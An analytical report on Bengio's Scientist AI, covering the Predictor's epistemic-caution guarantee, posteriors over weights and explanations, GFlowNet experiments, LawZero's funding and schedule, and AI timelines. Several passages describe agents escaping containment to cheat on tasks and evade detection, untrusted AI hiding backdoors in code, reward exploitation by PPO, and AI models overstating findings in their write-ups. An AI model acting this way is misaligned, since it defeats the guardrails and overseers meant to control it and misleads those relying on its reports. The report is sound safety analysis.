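The 2026 paper defines the kind of overconfidence that the Predictor must avoid. For a chosen level ρ, a query counts as a failure if Q is above 1 − ρ/2 while P_n is below 1 − ρ, or if Q is below ρ/2 while P_n is above ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails when it gives less than 5% to something whose posterior probability is above 10%, or more than 95% to something whose posterior probability is below 90%. Here are some possible answers to whether an action is harmful:

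| Predictor's answer | Exact posterior | Failure at ρ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15% | yes |
| 3% | 8% | no |
| 97% | 85% | yes |
| 30% | 70% | no |

The last row has the largest error but is not a failure, because an answer of 30% doesn't express confidence. Training is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the queries users make approaches zero as training continues.

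Bengio and colleagues prove that their Predictor has this property, but the proof adds little to its main assumption. In every failure, Q and P_n are more than ρ/2 apart, and they assume that such gaps become rare with more training. They do not estimate how much computation this would take. The guarantee also limits only the share of queries that fail. If one query in a thousand fails, a guardrail that checks a million actions will be wrongly confident in a thousand cases, and an agent looking for weaknesses may find these cases more often than by chance.

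Epistemic caution is also harder to measure than calibration. Researchers can compute the expected calibration error (ECE) by comparing predictions with outcomes, but measuring epistemic caution requires the exact posterior, which they can compute only for very small problems.

### Two posteriors that can disagree

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that most earlier work combining deep learning with Bayesian modelling tried to represent a posterior over a network's weights. They propose instead "a neural network (not a distribution over neural networks) that generates explanatory hypotheses". The uncertainty is in the different causal models that this one network generates.

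A model can have an accurate weight posterior and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a language model trains on 1,000 web pages about a mushroom species, and 900 call it poisonous while 100 call it harmless. All 900 copied one field guide, and all 100 copied another. Averaging the model's predictions over the weight posterior gives "poisonous" a probability of about 90%, with an uncertainty of around one percentage point. This is the correct probability that the next page will call the mushroom poisonous.

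Whether the species is poisonous is a separate question. Suppose that each guide is right four times out of five, that poisonous and harmless were equally likely beforehand, and that the number of copies doesn't depend on which guide is right. If the species is poisonous, the first guide is right and the second wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it is harmless, the reverse is true, which has the same probability. The probability that the species is poisonous is therefore still 50%. Another 9,000 copied pages in the same proportions would narrow the posterior over the weights around 90% but leave this probability at 50%.

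A network's answers can also match the posterior over explanations without the network having a posterior over its weights. Somebody could simulate a million species, each with two fallible guides and a random number of copies, and train a network with AdamW to predict from the pages whether each species is poisonous. The network would have only one setting of the weights, but given enough simulations, it would learn to ignore the copies and answer 50% in this case.

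The two kinds of posterior are the same when each setting of the weights corresponds to one explanation. The mushroom network with two weights comes close, but even setting A, which relies on the cap, fits more than one causal theory. The red pigment may be the poison, or poisonous species may tend to be red. The theories differ on whether peeling off the red skin makes the mushroom safe to eat, and being certain about the weights would not settle this.

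Methods for weight posteriors would apply directly to one part of the 2025 design, which allows a theory to include the weights of a small, specialized predictor when nothing simpler explains the data. Bengio and colleagues consider this a last resort, because such a theory takes many bits to write down and therefore has a very low prior.

### Where weight posteriors could still help

The best opportunity to use Bayesian adapters is the short-term plan from 2025, which is to fine-tune an existing leading model as a guardrail in case dangerous agents arrive before the full system is ready. Bayesian adapters suit this task because labelled examples of serious harm are scarce and the answer is yes or no. Suppose nine of ten draws from an adapter's posterior give an action a 2% chance of causing harm, and the tenth gives 40%. The average is 5.8%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would block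 the action. An ordinary adapter would probably have given about 2%, and the guardrail would have allowed the action.

There is moderate evidence that this would work well. In the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, temperature scaling was often about as good, and results on unfamiliar inputs, which matter most for a guardrail, were mixed. The short-term plan also involves training the model to generate short explanations and translate text into statements with probabilities, and a weight posterior helps with neither. Bengio and colleagues regard fine-tuning as a temporary solution because a pretrained model may keep human-like tendencies learned by imitation.

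For the same reason, adapters have no obvious place in the long-term system. The 2026 design does not start the Predictor from a pretrained language model. The paper adds that experiments that do could still provide evidence about safety and accuracy. Adapters might be useful in those experiments.

Weight uncertainty might also show where the Predictor approximates P_n badly. The 2026 paper lists an estimator of such errors as future work, which would allow the guardrail to be stricter where the Predictor is less reliable. Disagreement between weight settings is a natural candidate, but it mostly reflects a lack of training data. The Predictor can train on as many simulated examples as its developers can generate, so its errors come largely from limited computation. Bengio and colleagues call this source of error "computational uncertainty".

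If a network is too small to recognize copied pages, then after a billion simulated examples its weight posterior would be extremely narrow, and nearly every draw from it would give the same wrong answer. Weight uncertainty could still help with kinds of questions that the simulations hardly covered.

Scientist AI can also look for errors without a weight posterior. The statement that P_n(y | x) is below 5% is either true or false, so the Predictor can estimate its probability. If that estimate is only 60%, the guardrail should not rely on the 5% limit. Another check compares the Predictor's direct answer with the one it gives using the Explainer. If the direct answer about the species were 80% instead of 56.5%, at least one of the two answers would have to be wrong. Neither check would catch an error that affects all of the Predictor's answers consistently, and nobody has compared these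 checks with weight uncertainty in an experiment.

The argument from IVON is weaker. IVON matches AdamW on GPT-2, which shows that a Bayesian objective can be used without losing accuracy. But IVON keeps the ordinary next-token loss and adds a little noise to the weights. Scientist AI changes what the network has to predict, and training it involves searching a vast number of possible explanations. The IVON results don't show how much compute that search takes.

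In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect a good Predictor to keep all the predictive power of a standard language model with the same architecture, data and compute. They support this with a construction that recovers next-token probabilities from the posterior. Given any beginning of a text, the probability that the next token is, say, "poisonous" is the posterior probability of the statement that "poisonous" comes next. The construction shows that a good Predictor would contain this information, but not that training could produce such a Predictor with the same resources. They report no experiment and describe the claim as an engineering requirement.

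### Sampling chains of reasoning

More relevant evidence comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a method for training a network to generate objects with probabilities proportional to a reward. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. Yoshua Bengio worked on it, and the 2026 paper compares its Explainer to this work.

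Suppose a story begins with a hungry cat (X) and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry (Y). A good middle sentence (Z) might be that the cat ate a mouse. A language model can easily calculate the probability of the whole story XZY, but it writes from left to right and so cannot directly sample a middle that fits the ending. Hu and colleagues use the probability of the whole story as the reward for Z. Sampling Z in proportion to this reward is the same as sampling from the posterior over Z given X and Y. If X is a question, Y its answer and Z a chain of reasoning, the same method samples explanations of the answer.

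One common form of GFlowNet training minimizes

(log C + log q(Z) − log R(Z))²

where R(Z) is the reward, q(Z) is the probability that the network generates Z, and C is the sum of the rewards of all possible Z. Suppose only three middles are possible, with rewards of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, so C is 0.01. The loss is zero for all three when the network generates them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average reward, would favour generating the first one every time.

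In practice, C is unknown because nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts. Hu and colleagues avoid needing C by comparing a text with shorter versions of itself. If stopping after ten tokens has twice the reward of stopping after five, the network should be twice as likely to produce the ten-token version, whatever C is.

The first test of the method used a task with a known answer. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, had to generate whole numbers up to 100, each equally often. The KL divergence of its outputs from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001 after training with the method. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, taught the model to produce valid numbers but left some far more common than others. Every valid number earned the same reward, so producing them equally often would not have increased the reward.

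In a harder test, GPT-J had to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that accepted only two at a time. Hu and colleagues trained it on 1,000 problems with three or four numbers and 50 worked solutions. These are the accuracies on new problems, in percent:

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
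| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The GFlowNet's advantage was large even on problems longer than any in training. PPO found high-reward sequences that weren't valid calculations. The reward came from the language model's own probabilities, which were not a reliable measure of reasoning quality, and maximizing it exploited their errors.

The team also trained GPT-J to decide whether sentences from film reviews were subjective or objective. For each sentence, they sampled ten explanations from the model and took the majority answer. With 10 labelled examples, accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With 20, the figures were 81.1% and 69.1%. With 50, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7% against 87.7%. As with posteriors over adapter weights, the benefit was largest when data were scarce.

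All of these experiments used LoRA adapters with a single set of weights, so they show that a network can sample from a posterior over explanations without a distribution over its own weights.

However, the posterior in these experiments still falls short of the one Scientist AI needs. Both the prior and the likelihood come from a language model, so the samples reflect the probabilities that model assigns to texts. If it assigns too much probability to a common misconception, even an exact sampler will reproduce the error. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, and so does not address hallucination or poor calibration. Except for the random-number test, their tests measured the quality or diversity of the output, not whether the sampling probabilities were correct.

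Another difficulty is that a sampler of texts spreads its probability over every way of phrasing an explanation, so when an idea can be expressed in many ways, each individual sentence may look improbable. Scientist AI avoids this by having the Explainer propose a statement and the Predictor separately estimate how likely it is to be true. Hu and colleagues did not test this separation.

### From 6 billion to 235 billion weights

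Later work has extended the method to images, prompts and much larger models. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to sample chains of reasoning about images, and argues that this covers more of the possible reasoning than PPO. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) also samples several chains per question but keeps only the highest-scoring answer. This discards information that a guardrail would need. If three chains conclude that an action is safe and two that it is dangerous, a Bayesian prediction should reflect the disagreement.

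*GFlowPO* (2026) uses a GFlowNet to find effective prompts. It also lists earlier applications of GFlowNets to puzzles, prompts for image generators, and searches for inputs that make a model misbehave.

The largest experiments build on *FlowRL* (2025), which trains models to produce many correct solutions instead of concentrating on one. FlowRL estimates C, the sum of all rewards, with a small extra network. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that this network caused serious problems. It starts from random weights and has only a few hundred steps to learn, while the language model is already well trained. In one FlowRL run, the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. Replacing the extra network's output with random numbers did not reduce average accuracy, which rose slightly from 35.6% to 36.2%.

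GFlowRL instead estimates log C from the group of answers that the model already generates for each prompt. This kept training stable. A model with 14 billion weights trained with GFlowRL reached a rating of 2,048 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, compared with 1,904 for FlowRL at the same size. GFlowRL also worked for mathematics on Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion weights, about 22 billion of them active for any one token. FlowRL failed to converge on that model.

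This is good evidence that training a model to match a distribution can work at a large scale, which was uncertain after Hu and colleagues had to stop at 6 billion weights. The distribution itself is less relevant to Scientist AI. GFlowRL aims to generate each answer with a probability proportional to

original model's probability × exp(β × reward)

where β controls how strongly the reward counts. The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, but a checker's verdict takes the place of the likelihood. If a correct and an incorrect solution are equally probable at first, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 3, the correct one should become about 20 times as probable as the other. This works for mathematics and code because a program can check the results. No program can check whether the author of a field guide really tested a mushroom.

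The match is also only approximate. To keep training stable, GFlowRL adjusts for the length of each answer and limits the effect of unusually large errors. Liu and colleagues prove what the ideal solution looks like without the length adjustment, but they don't prove that training reaches it.

GFlowRL, like the method of Hu and colleagues, starts from a pretrained model, which helps because good explanations are hard to find. A sampler that has never generated a particular theory gets no direct signal of how well it fits the data. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the problem to looking for all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. A pretrained model already generates many plausible candidates, so training only has to adjust their probabilities. The 2026 Predictor does not start from a pretrained model, so the success at 235 billion weights does not show that the full design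 would train well.

As a partial remedy, the 2025 paper suggests giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. That would help in well-studied fields, but less with questions such as what a new AI agent will do, for which there are few good theories to start from.

### No results from a prototype yet

LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research on Scientist AI, had published no results from a prototype by late November 2026. The only experiment in its listed research tests whether language models can detect noise added to their internal activations. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect it, often with perfect accuracy, but the experiment does not involve a Predictor or Explainer. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a 10 November article, describes Scientist AI as still being built.

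LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the July announcement of the new paper, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions experiments that could test those assumptions. The experiments proposed in the paper include asking the same question in different words or languages to see whether the probability changes, and checking whether the Predictor gives different answers to "the guide called this species poisonous" and "this species is poisonous".

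Researchers could test this more directly in a small simulated world. With a few hundred species and guides of known reliability, they could calculate P_n exactly and count how often a trained Predictor violates epistemic caution. They could then make the world larger and see whether the computation needed to keep violations rare grows slowly enough to be feasible at the scale of the real world.

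## Whether the pace is fast enough for Scientist AI

LawZero aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. A full Scientist AI trained from scratch is further away. It needs a training method that nobody has yet shown to work, and training it at the scale of the leading models would take billions of dollars. Forecasts of when AI will match or outperform human experts range from about 2028 to 2050, but AI agents are already causing serious incidents. Faster progress on weight posteriors would help the guardrail a little but would hardly help the full system.

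### Three aims with different deadlines

A guardrail on existing models has no single deadline, since it reduces harm from the day a company installs it. But it has to keep up with the agents it checks. In an April 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. A guardrail that works on the agents of 2027 could therefore fail on those of 2029.

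A full Scientist AI has to be ready before companies depend on agents that nobody can control. Companies will also want it to do what agents do. Bengio now plans to build an agent on top of the Predictor, which would estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm. This step comes after the guardrail in his research programme, so it lengthens the schedule. The deadline may also come early if companies let untrusted AI systems design their successors, because such systems could hide backdoors in the code they write. Bengio's most urgent request to companies is not to allow this.

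A research tool built for a slowdown only has to be useful before the slowdown ends, and it could be limited to one field. One of its jobs would be to choose experiments by their information gain, the amount of uncertainty a result should remove on average. In the mushroom example, the theory that red caps indicate poison has a probability of 8/9, and the theory that bitter smells do has a probability of 1/9. Testing another ordinary red mushroom would not help choose between them, because it has a 98% chance of being poisonous under both. Testing the odd red one with the mild smell should remove about 80% of the uncertainty, measured as entropy.

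The three aims need different Bayesian methods, and most of these are immature:

| Aim | Method it needs | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Calibrated yes-or-no answers from a fine-tuned model | Works on question sets with models of up to 32 billion weights, but untested on judging harm |
| Guardrail | Higher uncertainty about unfamiliar actions | Mixed results with Bayesian adapters |
| Guardrail | Sampling of short explanations | Works on a 235-billion-weight model when a program can check the answers |
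| Full Scientist AI | A training objective that only the exact posterior minimizes | A requirement in the 2026 paper, without a complete formula |
| Full Scientist AI | A search for good explanations without a pretrained model | No published test on language |
| Full Scientist AI | An estimate of the Predictor's own errors | Future work |
| Research tool | A posterior over theories in one field | Works in narrow domains with short descriptions |
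| Research tool | Estimates of information gain | Promising in one test with Bayesian adapters, which lacked a comparison with random choice |

Weight posteriors are a natural fit for the first two rows and the last. The methods for the full system do not require them.

### LawZero's money, staff and schedule

LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June 2025, with more than 15 researchers. In 2026 it had about 30 employees. Donors reportedly gave an initial US$30 million, and The Logic also reports that LawZero later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. In April 2026, Bengio said philanthropic funding totaled about US$35 million.

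Governments have since promised far more. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million).

According to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), the money will go toward a larger research team, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada from the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. On its home page, LawZero also lists support from the chip maker NVIDIA.

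LawZero plans to compare Scientist AI with leading language models on the same benchmarks. Its job advertisement for a *Director, Evaluations* describes a planned team of eight to ten people who would do this work independently of the researchers building the system, which should make the results more credible.

Bengio became more confident about the design during 2026. In January he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. In April he said the work would not take a decade, because Scientist AI could reuse the tools behind current models. He described "the coming year or two" as a time for engineering, according to his interviewer, Wiblin, and said more computing power and staff would speed up the work.

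The 2027 date for the first working products comes from Be Giant, a magazine. Such a product could work well without the safety guarantees. Bengio said in April that his mathematics requires training from scratch, and that fine-tuning an existing model would lose the guarantees.

LawZero therefore plans to train experimental models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch. It also plans to fine-tune a leading model with the new objective and measure whether the model becomes more honest without losing capability. Bengio hopes good results will persuade companies to pay for a large model trained from scratch.

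LawZero can probably afford to train the small models. Ordinary training of an 8-billion-weight model costs roughly $11,000 in chip time. If the new objective took a thousand times as much computation, the run would cost about $11 million. At the same prices, a run as large as Grok 4's would cost around $690 million, about three times the entire government commitment. Wiblin estimates that a frontier-scale Scientist AI would cost billions of dollars.

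### When agents might become dangerous

The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of prediction. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) gave much earlier dates in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Researcher Ege Erdil gave estimates on 27 November in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They forecast different things:

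| Forecaster | What the forecast measures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Institute, median expert | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | 2050 |
| Institute, median superforecaster | The same | 2047 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
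| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, leading to AI better than any human expert | 20% chance before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions. The Institute's milestone requires success in every occupation on the list, so its date depends on the slowest one, while Patel's earliest date is for AI research alone. But Patel's 2030 forecast also covers every field, sets an even higher standard, and is still 17 to 20 years earlier than the Institute's, so the two disagree about more than definitions. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since the Institute polled its panel in April and May. Earlier in the year, Patel also thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he changed his mind largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

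None of these forecasts includes a date for dangerous agents. An agent good at hacking and avoiding detection could do great harm long before AI outperforms the best lawyers and architects.

In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio writes that agents have already caused serious incidents. In the preceding months, he says, agents took actions that would be crimes if a person took them. Some escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to evade detection. Others coordinated toward goals that nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. His references include METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

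Bengio argues that such incidents could become more severe. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding actions that achieve its goals, and larger models with more training search more effectively, so they should also get better at finding unintended ways to achieve those goals. He presents this as a hypothesis about the causes. The incidents are better evidence that harmful behaviour exists now than that it will grow at any particular rate.

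LawZero's schedule looks comfortable on some of these forecasts and very tight on others. A guardrail in 2027 would be too late for the incidents of 2026, but it could still help with later, more capable agents. If the small models succeed by spring 2028, at the end of Bengio's "year or two", companies would have about two decades to build a large version under the Institute's forecast. Patel's forecast would leave them roughly half a year before AI matches the best AI researchers, which is almost certainly too short to agree on the project, train the model and turn it into a useful agent.

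### Would more money finish the job?

On the optimistic view, the gap is closing and the remaining work mostly needs funding. Its supporters can point to how quickly Muon and GFlowNet training spread to very large models once someone paid for the experiments. A small team produced IVON's results on GPT-2, so a larger one might solve the remaining problems faster.

The design of Scientist AI also makes this view more plausible, because Bengio expects to keep the neural networks, the raw text and most of the training tools that companies already use. In April he described the remaining problem as "more a matter of having the right resources for training". Since then, Canada and Germany have committed up to about six times what LawZero had raised from philanthropy.

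However, Muon already worked on small models when Moonshot AI scaled it up, and Scientist AI has not reached that stage. Its training objective has no complete published formula, and Bengio acknowledges that LawZero needs to test how well it works. More money lets researchers try more ideas at once, but nobody knows how many they will have to try. The optimistic view is reasonable for the guardrail but premature for the full system.

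Persuading companies could also take time. Bengio told Wiblin that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might have more reason to gamble on a different approach, and Bengio found this plausible.

### Small and narrow gains

A more sceptical reader could accept the Bayesian results but consider them too small to affect the schedule. In the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, temperature scaling was often about as good as Bayesian adapters. IVON has matched an older optimizer only on models far smaller than today's largest.

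A company can already fine-tune a model to recognize harmful actions, then fit a temperature in seconds to calibrate its probabilities. If a Bayesian adapter lowers the average NLL by a few hundredths of a nat, the guardrail becomes slightly better but is not ready any sooner. Finding enough examples of serious harm and judging the effects of long sequences of actions are likely to take far longer than choosing between temperature scaling and a Bayesian adapter.

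But average NLL can barely improve even when a guardrail gets much better at blocking harmful actions. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that an ordinary guardrail gives each harmful action a 1% chance of causing harm, while a Bayesian one gives it 10%. If they do equally well on all other actions, the Bayesian guardrail's average NLL is only 0.0023 nats lower. Yet if both block any action they give more than a 5% chance of causing harm, only the Bayesian guardrail blocks the harmful actions, and it blocks all of them.

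The benchmark's question sets would not reveal a difference like this. A better test would use rare, unfamiliar kinds of harm and measure how many each guardrail catches at the same rate of false alarms. Until someone runs that test, the sceptics are right that there is not enough evidence to include Bayesian adapters in the schedule, but it is too early to rule them out.

### Progress on the wrong posterior

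A third view is that results on weight posteriors are no evidence of when Scientist AI will be ready, because it needs a posterior over explanations. LawZero's plan for the full system would be the same even if IVON had failed on GPT-2 and every Bayesian adapter had lost to temperature scaling.

This argument is convincing for the full Scientist AI, but it goes too far for the guardrail and the research tool. Better weight posteriors might improve both, but neither depends on them.

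If weight posteriors are the wrong measure of progress toward Scientist AI, we need others. One is how closely a small Predictor matches the exact posterior in a simulated world. Another is whether a model with several billion weights, trained from scratch, is more honest than an ordinary language model and just as accurate. No results have been published on either, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Bengio's estimate of less than a decade is based on the theory and on similarities to existing training methods.

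### AI research assistants

AI systems could speed up the work on Scientist AI. They have become very good at mathematics, and Scientist AI needs mathematical work on its training objective and on how much computation its guarantees require. They could also test thousands of possible objectives automatically in a small simulated world, where each objective can be scored against the exact posterior.

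In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested a similar ability. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated their findings, so a team relying on them would have to spend time checking. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of the ability to invent one.

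Scientist AI needs a new training method, so this is evidence against counting on AI to invent it soon. It is weaker evidence against relying on AI for help with proofs and programming, where an assistant could save time without coming up with the central idea. Models are also improving quickly, so a test from October may soon be out of date.

Even very good AI assistants would not necessarily help Scientist AI arrive before dangerous agents, because companies building agents can use them too. Suppose Scientist AI needs five more years and dangerous agents need four. If AI doubles the speed of both, Scientist AI takes two and a half years and the agents take two. The gap shrinks from a year to six months, but the agents still come first. Scientist AI would come first only if its speedup were more than 1.25 times the agents' speedup.

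That is possible if its main obstacles are mathematical and the companies' main obstacle is computing power. But companies have far more money for running assistants. LawZero would also have to be careful with code from AI systems it does not trust, given Bengio's warning about backdoors. Proofs are safer to delegate, because a computer can check every step.

### Slowdowns

A slowdown could change the order by delaying agents while work on Scientist AI continues. Bengio proposes an agreement that a group of countries could start and others could join. Its members would promise to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate other countries, and to share the benefits. If such an agreement paused the largest training runs everywhere for a year, it might delay dangerous agents by most of a year. Under Patel's forecast, the half-year gap between a successful small model and AI that matches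 the best AI researchers would then grow to almost a year and a half.

Slowdowns by a single company seem to achieve much less. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals have not stopped, which probably explains much of the difference.

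At the same rate, one company would have to delay for about 17 years to postpone dangerous capabilities by a year. That figure is not a literal prediction, but it illustrates why a useful slowdown has to include most of the leading developers. The estimate for Anthropic is not evidence that a coordinated pause would fail, though it does mean that voluntary delays of a few weeks are no reason to revise forecasts of whether Scientist AI will be ready in time.

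The rules of a slowdown would also matter. Under a limit on the largest training runs, LawZero could still train its small models and go ahead with the proof of concept. A full-size Scientist AI would need an exemption, because training it would be one of the largest runs.
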